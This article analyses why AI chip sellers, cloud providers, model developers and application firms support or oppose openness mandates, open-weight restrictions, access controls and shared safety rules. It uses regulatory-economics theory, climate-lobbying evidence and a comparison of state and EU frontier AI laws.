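# Which companies resist openness mandates and access controls on frontier AI, and why

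## The companies involved and the kinds of rule they face

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies can afford to build one, and governments have begun to write rules for them. These rules vary widely. Some would make every developer test its models and report the results. Others would require developers to hand their models to outsiders, or forbid them from doing so. Still others limit who may buy AI chips or use AI services.

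Companies lobby over all of these, and the same company often supports one and opposes another. Economists have long explained such behaviour by arguing that firms favour regulation that hurts their competitors more than themselves, but predicting a company's position this way requires knowing what it sells and who buys it.

### From chip to application

The chain begins with hardware. Training a frontier model, and running it for customers afterwards, takes large numbers of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), name Nvidia and Google as the dominant designers of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. (Nobel is an electrical engineer and his co-authors teach law. Sharma also sits on Microsoft's Responsible AI Committee, which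 is worth knowing in a debate about company interests.)

Nvidia sells mainly to companies that run data centres. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026, or about 93%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The share was similar a quarter earlier, at $89.0 billion out of $96.2 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026). A little over half of the October figure came from hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rest came from specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%. Nvidia therefore gains when more people run more AI, and who trained the model matters less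 to it. Many of its customers also write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface, which makes it hard to switch to other chips.

Cloud providers buy or design chips and rent out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this market, followed by smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. Renting lets developers use hardware they could not afford to buy, but the provider sets the price, decides who gets capacity first and writes the contract. The term "compute suppliers" here covers both chip sellers and cloud providers.

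Model developers are the suppliers' customers. The position of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is unusually clear because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. It had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), or about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the revenue comes mainly from the Claude models. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that enterprise customers account for roughly 80% of revenue.

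Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, compared with revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceXAI among its suppliers. SpaceXAI also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude. A developer with obligations this large has to sell a great deal of model access for years, so a rule that affects its sales also affects its solvency.

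Application firms, or downstream firms, build products on models they did not train. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a healthcare technology company that adapts an open model to its own medical data and then decides whether to share the resulting diagnostic tool. Such a firm can pay a developer for access to a closed model, or it can download an open one and pay a cloud provider to run it.

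Several companies have more than one of these roles. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. At Anthropic's IPO price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the listing. A rule that cut into Claude's sales would therefore hurt Google as a shareholder, computing supplier and reseller but help it as the maker of Gemini, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is larger.

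Nvidia has also expanded beyond chips and publishes its own models. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist reported in *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers post models for others to download.

### What it means to open a model

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open, instead of calling the whole system "open" or "closed" as people usually do. The components are computing hardware, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's answers), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Different parties hold them. A news publisher may own part of the training data, a developer owns the weights, and a chip company owns the design of the hardware. Lawmakers who demand "open AI" therefore have to choose a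 component, and that choice determines whose property must be opened.

The components also limit one another. If a model's weights are free but it runs only on a few proprietary chip clusters, most people still cannot use it. A closed model also limits the transparency of any open-source application that calls it.

Most of the policy fight concerns model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A large model has billions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it.

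Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through a chat window or programming interface. Claude and ChatGPT's main models work this way. OpenAI has given some outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, closer access for testing, under strict control. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence can still substantially restrict their use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate permission, and an attached policy listed forbidden uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek attached far fewer conditions to its R1 model, allowing commercial use, modification and distillation, which is the training of another model on R1's outputs.

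More open developers also publish their training data and training code, so that outsiders can check how a model was made or rebuild it. Almost no frontier developers do this. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten prominent models from 2024 and 2025, six of which had downloadable weights. Five of those six came with neither training data nor training code. The sixth, Nvidia's Nemotron-4, came with its training code and part of its data, but still did not meet the definition of open-source AI maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a body that sets standards for open software. The French developer Mistral, which has a reputation for openness, declined to describe the data behind its 7B model, citing competition.

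The survey also shows that labeling a company open or closed says little about it, because some companies release the weights of some models and withhold others. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. xAI released the weights of Grok 1 but not Grok 4.1. OpenAI, long the standard example of a closed developer, published open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025.

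### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer that sells access to a model through a service keeps control of the model after the sale. It can repair a fault overnight, add a filter, read the logs for signs of abuse, or cut off a customer. All of this depends on the model running on machines that the developer or its partner controls.

A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, because other people can copy the files. The developer cannot update those copies, enforce safeguards on them or stop a harmful use. It can ask a website to delete the original, but the copies remain. It can write a stricter licence for its next model, which law-abiding companies will respect, but the old model stays in circulation. The safeguards inside the model are also unreliable. Nobel and colleagues cite work by Pranav Gade and others on how cheaply one can remove the safety training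 from a version of Llama 2.

Governments face the same difficulty. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI. Nobel and colleagues judge such a ban nearly unworkable for weights already online, because enforcing it would require invasive surveillance. Hardware is easier to control. Someone who has the weights of a very large model still needs suitable chips to run it, so a chip shortage can restrict use even when the weights can't be recalled.

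The effects of a law that compels a release are harder to undo than those of a law that forbids one. If a legislature lifts a ban, the developer can publish the model the next day, but repealing a mandate does not recall copies already released. The same is true of companies' own decisions. A closed developer can open a model later, but an open developer can close only its future models.

### The main companies

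Release practices change from one model to the next, and Nobel and colleagues last checked them in February 2026. Revenue sources are even harder to determine. Anthropic and Nvidia earn nearly all their money from AI, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also earn it from advertising, software and ordinary cloud business, so identifying their largest source of AI revenue takes some judgment. Most developers also sell their own application, usually a chatbot, so "several" refers only to companies whose reach extends beyond that.

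| Company | Place in the chain | Largest source of AI revenue | Release practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | Access to Claude, mostly for businesses | Closed |
| OpenAI | Model developer | ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to its models | Leading models closed; gpt-oss weights downloadable |
| Google | Several: chips, cloud, models, applications; shareholder in Anthropic | Cloud computing and model access | Gemini closed; Gemma weights under a restricted licence |
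| Meta | Several: models and the social platforms that use them | Advertising, which AI helps to target | Llama 4 weights under a restricted licence; later models case by case |
| Microsoft | Several: cloud, models, applications; shareholder in Anthropic | Cloud computing and AI features in its software | Resells closed models, including Claude; publishes weights of its small Phi models |
| Amazon | Several: chips, cloud, models; shareholder in Anthropic | Cloud computing | Sells its Nova models as a service; resells Claude |
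| Nvidia | Several: chips, models, a site for sharing models (purchase agreed); shareholder in Anthropic | Data-centre chips and systems | Nemotron-4 weights and training code public, data in part |
| Mistral | Model developer | Sales of models and services to businesses | Some weights downloadable; training data private |
| DeepSeek | Model developer | Paid access to its own models | R1 weights downloadable under a permissive licence |
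| Typical application firm | Downstream | Subscriptions to its product | No frontier model to release |

### What the rules command

A shared safety rule requires every developer above some threshold to test its models, report on them or submit to audits. It applies to both open and closed models, and in its basic form it lets the developer sell or publish the model afterwards.

An openness mandate is a legal duty to publish a model's weights, or other resources that let outsiders adapt it. The European Union's AI Act rewards openness without requiring it. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a 2025 draft article by Nobel and colleagues, notes that the Act lightens the duties on models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. A government can also make openness a condition of its own purchases. It might require open documentation and compatible interfaces but let the model itself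 stay private.

Open-weight restrictions limit the release or use of open-weight models. Access controls are export-style rules on who may buy chips, rent computing power or use a model, and where. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2023. The Biden administration added a broader framework in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

An openness mandate would require developers to publish their model weights, while an open-weight restriction would stop them from doing so. The mandate would force Anthropic to give away the models it charges for, whereas the restriction would take nothing from it and might remove some cheaper competitors. DeepSeek already publishes its weights, so the mandate would change little for it, but the restriction would end its usual way of releasing models. Nvidia has a direct stake in chip controls, which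 restrict sales of its product, and a much weaker one in a testing duty that falls on developers. Reporting that one of these companies "opposes regulation" therefore tells readers very little unless the regulation is named.

A rule's wording can also make it hard to tell which kind it is. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, looked like a shared safety rule but may also have been an open-weight restriction. It would have required safety certifications, along with monitoring and other obligations that continued after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that no open-weight frontier model could have met those obligations, because its developer no longer controls the copies. If they are right, closed and open developers had good reason to read the bill differently.

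Export law creates a similar problem for open developers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Open developers publish weights on sites that anyone in the world can visit, so an export control on weights would prohibit open publication altogether, including to Americans. A closed developer could comply by checking who its customers are.

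## How a rule raises or lowers a company's profit

A rule costs money to obey, but it also changes what a company's competitors, suppliers and customers do, and those changes can matter more than the cost of obeying. The change in a company's yearly profit is the sum of four parts:

Change in profit = −C + R + M + V

C is the company's own compliance cost, including staff, tests, audits, lawyers and any sales the rule forbids. A ban on exporting chips therefore gives a chip seller a large C even if the paperwork is trivial.

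R is the profit the company gains or loses because the rule changes its rivals' costs. It includes sales that shift between the company and its rivals and any change in the price the company can charge. R is positive when a rule burdens rivals more than the company. It is negative when a rule lowers rivals' costs, as an openness mandate would if they could run a published model instead of training their own.

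M is the profit the company gains or loses because complements change in price or availability. A complement is a product that raises demand for another when it becomes cheaper. Cheap models raise demand for chips and for the applications that downstream firms build on those models.

V is the value of certainty, or of having one rule instead of many. Suppose a company thinks the government is equally likely to do nothing or to pass a rule that would cost the company $60 million a year. Its expected cost is $30 million a year, so a settled rule that costs $20 million a year lowers that by $10 million, and the company also saves money by being able to plan.

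### An invented example

In a made-up example, developer A has yearly revenue of $10 billion and developer B has $100 million. A new rule costs every developer $20 million a year in tests and audits, which is 0.2% of A's revenue and 20% of B's. B closes because it was earning less than $20 million a year in profit.

A wins 30% of B's sales, or $30 million, which adds $15 million in profit at a 50% margin. The rule costs A $20 million, so A is $5 million worse off even after losing a competitor and has a reason to oppose the rule. If the rule also replaces conflicting state duties that cost A $10 million a year, A comes out $5 million ahead and has a reason to support it.

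A chip seller has no compliance cost, because the rule doesn't apply to it. But B used to buy $40 million of chips a year, and A needs only $12 million more to serve its new customers. The chip seller loses $28 million of sales, or $14 million of profit if its margin is also 50%.

| Yearly change in profit, $ million (invented) | C | R | M | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, state duties remain | −20 | +15 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
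| Developer A, state duties replaced | −20 | +15 | 0 | +10 | +5 |
| Chip seller | 0 | 0 | −14 | 0 | −14 |

B's customers also lose. Those who move to A have to rewrite software, repeat their tests and perhaps retrain staff, and they have one fewer supplier to bargain with. The customers behind the other $70 million of B's sales do without or find another way to do the work. If they moved to a third developer that bought the same chips, the chip seller would lose less. B's customers would be better off if B had published its weights, because they could keep running its last model after B closed, and A would then win fewer of them.

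Small changes to the example affect whether A gains or loses. A would break even without any relief from state duties if it won 40% of B's sales. It would gain $10 million if two companies like B closed. If lawmakers exempted small developers, as rules with a size threshold do, B would stay open and A would lose $20 million. It is therefore hard to say in general whether large developers gain from regulation, even when the cost as a share of revenue is a hundred times larger for a small competitor.

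### Why an industry might want to be regulated

George Stigler argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it", but that the industry usually acquires regulation and benefits from it (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). This challenged an older view among economists that governments regulate to protect the public from markets that work badly.

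Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no private company has. A company that can influence how the state uses this power can get things it couldn't get by competing. He named four: subsidies, limits on who may enter the market, rules on substitutes and complements, and fixed prices. Limits on entry correspond to R in the sum, and rules on complements to M. His evidence came from trucking regulation and occupational licensing in American states.

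Stigler's article has shaped economists' thinking for half a century, according to ProMarket (2021). Later scholars objected that it overstated business's power over regulators, and many economists came to describe regulation as the outcome of a struggle between groups with different interests. That description suits AI better, because Stigler wrote mostly about what "the industry" wants, and AI developers, chip sellers and application firms want different things.

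### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why companies within one industry might disagree. Antitrust law had long been concerned with predatory pricing, where a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one fails. Salop and Scheffman argued that the large company does better by raising the smaller one's costs. It doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it profits even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the large company sell more or charge more.

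Government rules can put a company's rivals at a disadvantage. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. They also cited Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract did more harm to small companies that relied on labour than to large ones that relied on machines.

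Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones. Each small company produces until the price just covers the cost of one more unit. When a rule raises that cost, the fringe produces less and the price goes up. The dominant company gains if the price, at its original output, rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and the elasticity εₛ measures how much more the fringe then produces.

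If the dominant company has 80% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 5, the bracket equals 2, so the price rises by half of the fringe's extra cost. A rule that adds $2 per unit to the fringe's costs and 50 cents to the dominant company's then raises the price by $1, and the dominant company earns 50 cents more per unit. But if buyers can easily go elsewhere, ε is large and the price hardly moves, so the dominant company earns almost 50 cents less per unit.

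The price effect could easily decide developer A's position. If its customers stay, a 0.05% price rise on revenue of $10 billion brings in $5 million, enough to cancel its loss. A's ability to raise prices may therefore matter more than how many of B's customers it wins.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerned variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. But the $20 million in the example is a fixed cost, which B pays however much it sells. It doesn't make one more unit more expensive to produce, so B has no reason to cut output or raise its price while it remains in business. A gains only if B closes or if the cost deters another company from entering. Many AI companies lose money for years while investors cover the losses, and a rival in that position may well pay the $20 million and carry on.

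Buyers usually lose from this because prices rise. Salop and Scheffman allowed for an exception when the measure also increases demand for the product. A safety rule might do that by making hospitals or banks more confident in AI systems. This effect belongs under V in the four-part sum because buyers are surer of what they are getting, and it gives developers a reason to support the rule even if they have no wish to hurt anyone.

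### Moral allies and uniform rules

Bruce Yandle came to a similar view while reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government's Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976. He expected businesses to fight the regulations. But he recalled in his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

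Yandle named his explanation after the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds and supply the public argument for them. Bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut. Regulators are content because the law is simple to administer. He thought private interests did best when they could attach themselves to a real public concern.

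The theory explains how a coalition forms but leaves open whether the rule is a good one. It doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or that drink is harmless. It is harder to apply when one company plays both parts. The staff of an AI developer may sincerely fear what frontier models can do, and the company may also profit from a rule that addresses the danger. The profit calculation would be the same if the staff had no such fear.

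Yandle's later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist with long government experience, concluded that such coalitions form everywhere but the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. The same company may therefore stress safety under one government and national competitiveness under another, even though its interests haven't changed.

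Yandle also wrote that some airline executives wanted relief from the uncertainty of a market without regulated, uniform prices. London's weavers had wanted something similar in the thirteenth century, and Magna Carta gave it to them by requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London standard. A uniform rule saves everyone trouble, but this one also put the costs of adjusting on weavers outside London.

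A uniform rule can also help a company's rivals. Suppose B, too, was paying $10 million a year to meet conflicting state duties. The new rule then adds only $10 million to B's costs, and B may survive. If it does, A pays $20 million, saves $10 million and wins no customers, so it loses $10 million instead of gaining $5 million. Large companies often ask for one national rule, which does save them money, but a company with a big legal department might profit more under confusing local rules that small competitors can't manage.

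### Making complements cheap

The theory of complements is more about helping the companies whose products make one's own more useful than about harming rivals. Joel Spolsky explained it for software companies in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Demand for a product rises when its complements become cheaper. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants its complements to become commodities, which are interchangeable goods that many competing sellers offer at prices close to cost.

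When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Hundreds of them began to make near-identical machines, computer prices fell, and Microsoft sold an operating system with almost every one. IBM had earlier published the technical details of its PC so that other firms could make cheap add-ins for it. Later, as it was becoming a consulting business, IBM spent millions on open-source software. Spolsky explained that customers who pay less for software have more to spend on consultants.

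The theory suggests that a chip seller should want models to be cheap and plentiful, and that a company selling model access should want cheap chips. A free model complements the chip seller's hardware and increases demand for it, but it is a substitute for what the model seller offers. The two companies can therefore disagree about open-weight models even when they agree on all the facts.

Spolsky's essay also gives reasons to be cautious about his theory. Sun Microsystems sold computers, yet it promoted Java, a system that let programs run on anyone's computer and so made Sun's own computers easier to replace. Spolsky attributed this to Sun's hatred of Microsoft. He also admitted that his account of why Netscape published the code of its web browser was shaky. Netscape's managers may have just gone along with what their programmers wanted. Because the theory can explain almost any release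 of free software after the event, it needs to be tested against companies' decisions not to release their software freely.

He also noted that switching to a free product still takes time and effort. StarOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, struggled because small differences between the programs annoyed people and wasted their time. By contrast, he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work at once. Software becomes a commodity only when switching takes no money or effort. If AI models are more like office software than hard drives, a rule that lets rivals offer similar models will take customers from a developer only slowly.

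### What companies did about climate rules

Climate policy offers a better test because it imposes costs on thousands of companies and has a long public record. In the 2020 article *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard asked why some companies lobbied for the cap-and-trade bill that the US House of Representatives passed in June 2009. The bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold permits for them.

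Kennard's model begins with two companies that sell the same product. A stricter rule raises both companies' costs per unit, but by different amounts. Each extra dollar of cost at either company raises the market price by about 33 cents. A company therefore loses 67 cents of margin for each dollar added to its own cost and gains 33 cents for each dollar added to its rival's. It gains overall only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own, so at most one of the two companies can gain. A company whose cost rises by $1 while its rival's rises by $1.50 still loses about 17 cents per unit.

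The aluminium industry shows how wide the gap can be. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter ran almost entirely on electricity from coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

Kennard tested the idea more broadly with data on 8,216 American public companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard measured rivals' costs by the share of a company's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. When this share was one standard deviation above average, the probability of supportive lobbying was about 70% higher than the base rate. Coal power use in a company's own area made little difference. Investors also seem to have expected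 uneven effects, since share prices in most manufacturing industries fell on average after the vote while a minority of companies gained.

These results modestly support R as a predictor. Kennard describes them as correlations. Missing data cut the samples to 2,722 companies for one measure and 531 for the other. Only 0.8% of companies lobbied in support, so a 70% increase raises that to about 1.4%. Most companies with something to gain didn't lobby, partly because a company that pays to lobby shares the benefit with others that don't.

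Foreign producers escape a domestic rule, so each one makes it harder for a domestic company to gain from it. In Kennard's model, a company with four competitors, all under the rule, gains if it is about 1.25 times as well prepared as its average rival. If two of the four are foreign, it must be 2.5 times as well prepared. In the data, the link between rivals' costs and support for a rule was weaker in industries with many imports or exports, but the difference was not statistically significant.

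Multinational companies supported the bill more often than others did. Many scholars had assumed that multinationals wanted national rules to match, which is the reasoning behind V. Kennard proposed instead that a company that buys its parts abroad may prefer rules that differ between countries, because it escapes a domestic rule that makes its rivals' parts more expensive. Multinationals that made finished goods were more likely to lobby for the bill than those at earlier stages of production. This fits Kennard's explanation but doesn't rule out the older explanation, since a company may have both motives.

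Opposition to climate action had a wider base than support. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2021) studies whether opposition spreads from heavy emitters to the companies they trade with. A carbon price makes aluminium more expensive, which hurts companies that buy aluminium and the mines that sell ore to the smelters. Cory, Lerner and Osgood's 2020 summary, which has the same title, describes data on more than 80 public coalitions with over 13,000 members. Of these coalitions, 27 opposed climate action. Most of the opposing companies and trade associations had no business in the industries that emit most or use most electricity. Companies that bought from heavy emitters, or sold to them, were much more likely to join the opposition.

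Groups that had publicly opposed cutting emissions accounted for 66% of American lobbying on climate policy. This shows the size of the coalition, though some members may have been lobbying for subsidies or exemptions. The finding supports the claim that a company can oppose a rule that doesn't apply to it, as the chip seller in the example would.

A rule that raises a supplier's costs can also drive away its customers. *Rewiring Supply Chains Through Uncoordinated Climate Policy* (Benincasa, Carradori and colleagues, 2024) found that suppliers under California's cap-and-trade programme were more likely to lose customers than comparable suppliers outside it, and less likely to find new ones. Their revenue and profitability also fell. The effect was stronger for suppliers of standardised goods, which agrees with Spolsky's point about hard drives and office software.

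A company's interests can also change after a rule takes effect. Kennard describes how local utilities, including Xcel Energy, opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that it could comply easily and that its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, could not. By 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter standard. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, argue that companies can move from opposition to support in this way over several rounds of policymaking, and that researchers have studied this shift too little.

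Profit doesn't fully explain a company's position. Lerner and Osgood argue in *Across the Boards* that company directors also learn from other firms and that fellow board members influence them. Two companies with the same costs may therefore take different positions.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The amount a company pays under a carbon price grows with every tonne it emits, and Kennard's model depends on that. AI developers would pay for much of their testing and auditing once per model, however many customers use it. Duties to monitor users are a partial exception, because they become more expensive as use grows. When developers pay a cost once per model, the gain from raising rivals' costs comes mostly from companies closing or never starting. Kennard's basic model leaves this out, since it assumes that both companies keep producing and that barriers keep newcomers out.

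Kennard's companies also sell identical goods, whereas AI models differ in quality. A developer with a much better model can pass on its costs without losing many customers. But a rival may release a better one within months, so a calculation based on this year's customers can soon be out of date.

An openness mandate that made a company publish its model's weights would give competitors something close to a working copy of the model. Climate rules have no equivalent, since a carbon price makes a power company pay for its emissions but doesn't make it give competitors its technology. Formal models of AI openness deal with this problem more directly than climate research can.

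Finally, Kennard could compare thousands of companies that each had a fairly clear place in one industry. There are only a few frontier developers, and for those with several roles, such as Google, a rule often raises profit in one role and lowers it in another.

### What to expect from each kind of company

Two factors predict a company's position in the same direction for every kind of rule. A company should be more favourable if the rule replaces conflicting duties it already has, and less favourable if its main rivals escape the rule.

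The effects of the other predictors depend on the rule. In the table, a plus sign means the characteristic makes support more likely, a minus sign means it makes opposition more likely, and zero means it has little direct effect. The symbol ± means that parts of the sum have opposite effects. The signs assume the company is based in the country that makes the rule.

| Characteristic of the company | Shared safety rule | Openness mandate | Open-weight restriction | Access control on chips and computing | Access control on models |
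|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger than rivals that the rule also covers | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Earns most of its money from a closed model | 0 or + | − | + | + | ± |
| Publishes the weights of its main models | 0 or − | 0 or + | − | 0 | − |
| Sells chips or rents out computing | − | + | − | − | − |
| Builds products on other companies' models | − | + | − | ± | ± |
| Sells heavily in the countries that a control would close | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − |

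The two uncertain signs under shared safety rules depend on whether duties continue after release, as those in SB 1047 would have. Closed developers have a plus sign under chip controls because these controls slow their foreign rivals. Access controls on models favor large companies because checking customers' identities is largely a fixed cost. Closed developers also lose foreign customers under these controls, but a rival that publishes its weights can't comply at all.

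## Who opposes safety rules that apply to every developer

A shared safety rule leaves developers free to sell or publish their models, so it should meet less resistance than a rule that requires or bans publishing weights. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have supported most American state laws of this kind. The opposition has come from trade groups, many of whose members aren't covered by the laws, and from large developers when lawmakers demanded more than the companies already did.

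### How a threshold decides who pays

Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by an American think tank, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates placing three models above the American line and around fifteen more between the two lines. By that count, the tenfold difference means the EU's heaviest duties apply to about six times as many models. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

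Training compute is a poor guide to whether a company can afford an audit, so the newer American laws add a revenue test. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $500 million a year, though in California smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents. The test protects small developers from a fixed cost that could ruin them, but it also imposes the full cost as soon as a company reaches the threshold. Suppose again that a rule costs every developer it covers $20 million a year. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $500 million goes from paying nothing to paying 4% of its revenue, or 40% of its profit if its margin is 10%. A growing company therefore has some reason to delay reaching the threshold, or to sell itself to a company already above it.

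A revenue test also exempts a developer that has raised billions from investors but has no customers yet. Anthropic's draft federal bill would build on its earlier framework, which closes this gap. The framework covers developers of very large models that each year earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) had argued for regulating large companies instead of individual models, partly because training-compute thresholds soon go out of date.

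### What a testing duty costs a company that already tests

A law's cost to a developer is the spending it requires minus what the developer would have spent anyway. If a law requires $20 million of testing, a developer that already spends $18 million must spend another $2 million, while a rival that spends $5 million must spend another $15 million.

Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said the duties in Illinois SB 315 mirror the testing that leading developers already do voluntarily, according to a news report that SoylentNews reposted. Some evidence suggests that "leading developers" is too broad. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. Another tracker gave Anthropic a B-minus for keeping the safety commitments companies made in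 Seoul in 2024, and other leading developers a C or worse. These grades are a year old and depend on what companies chose to publish. But if they are roughly right, a testing rule would give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers, which no threshold exempts, rather than over start-ups.

Under mandatory rules, even a company that tests thoroughly would lose the freedom to drop a test when it becomes inconvenient and to choose which outsiders see its systems. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, objected that SB 315 would force companies to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

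Open-weight developers had a more serious complaint about SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They could not have met some of its requirements, including being able to fully shut down a model and all its copies and modified versions. The bill treated a modified version as a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if someone had spent at least $10 million on computing to modify it. Below that amount, the original developer could still be responsible for versions that other people had modified. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer California, Illinois, Michigan or New York bills.

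### What the laws demand and who backed them

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute; operators of computing clusters | Testing, audits, ability to shut models down | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first serious violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice (2025) | Developers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
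| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the safety framework only above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, published safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large developers above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly outside audit | Up to $1 million for a first offence |
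| Massachusetts S.3178, as the Senate passed it (2026) | "Large frontier developers" | Safety framework, yearly audit, independent risk review every 120 days | Civil action by the attorney general |

The state fines are too small to explain much opposition. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes. A European fine of 3% of its revenue for those nine months would be nearly $1 billion.

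Large developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI had publicly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, but in August 2024 its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it, arguing that such rules should be federal. Meta and Google also opposed it, and Meta warned that it would discourage open release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. His support is hard to explain by xAI's compliance costs, since the company was about to train models well above the bill's threshold.

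Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. The bill's critics similarly argued that a fixed threshold might come to cover routine work and still miss small but capable models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment also reports that later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency.

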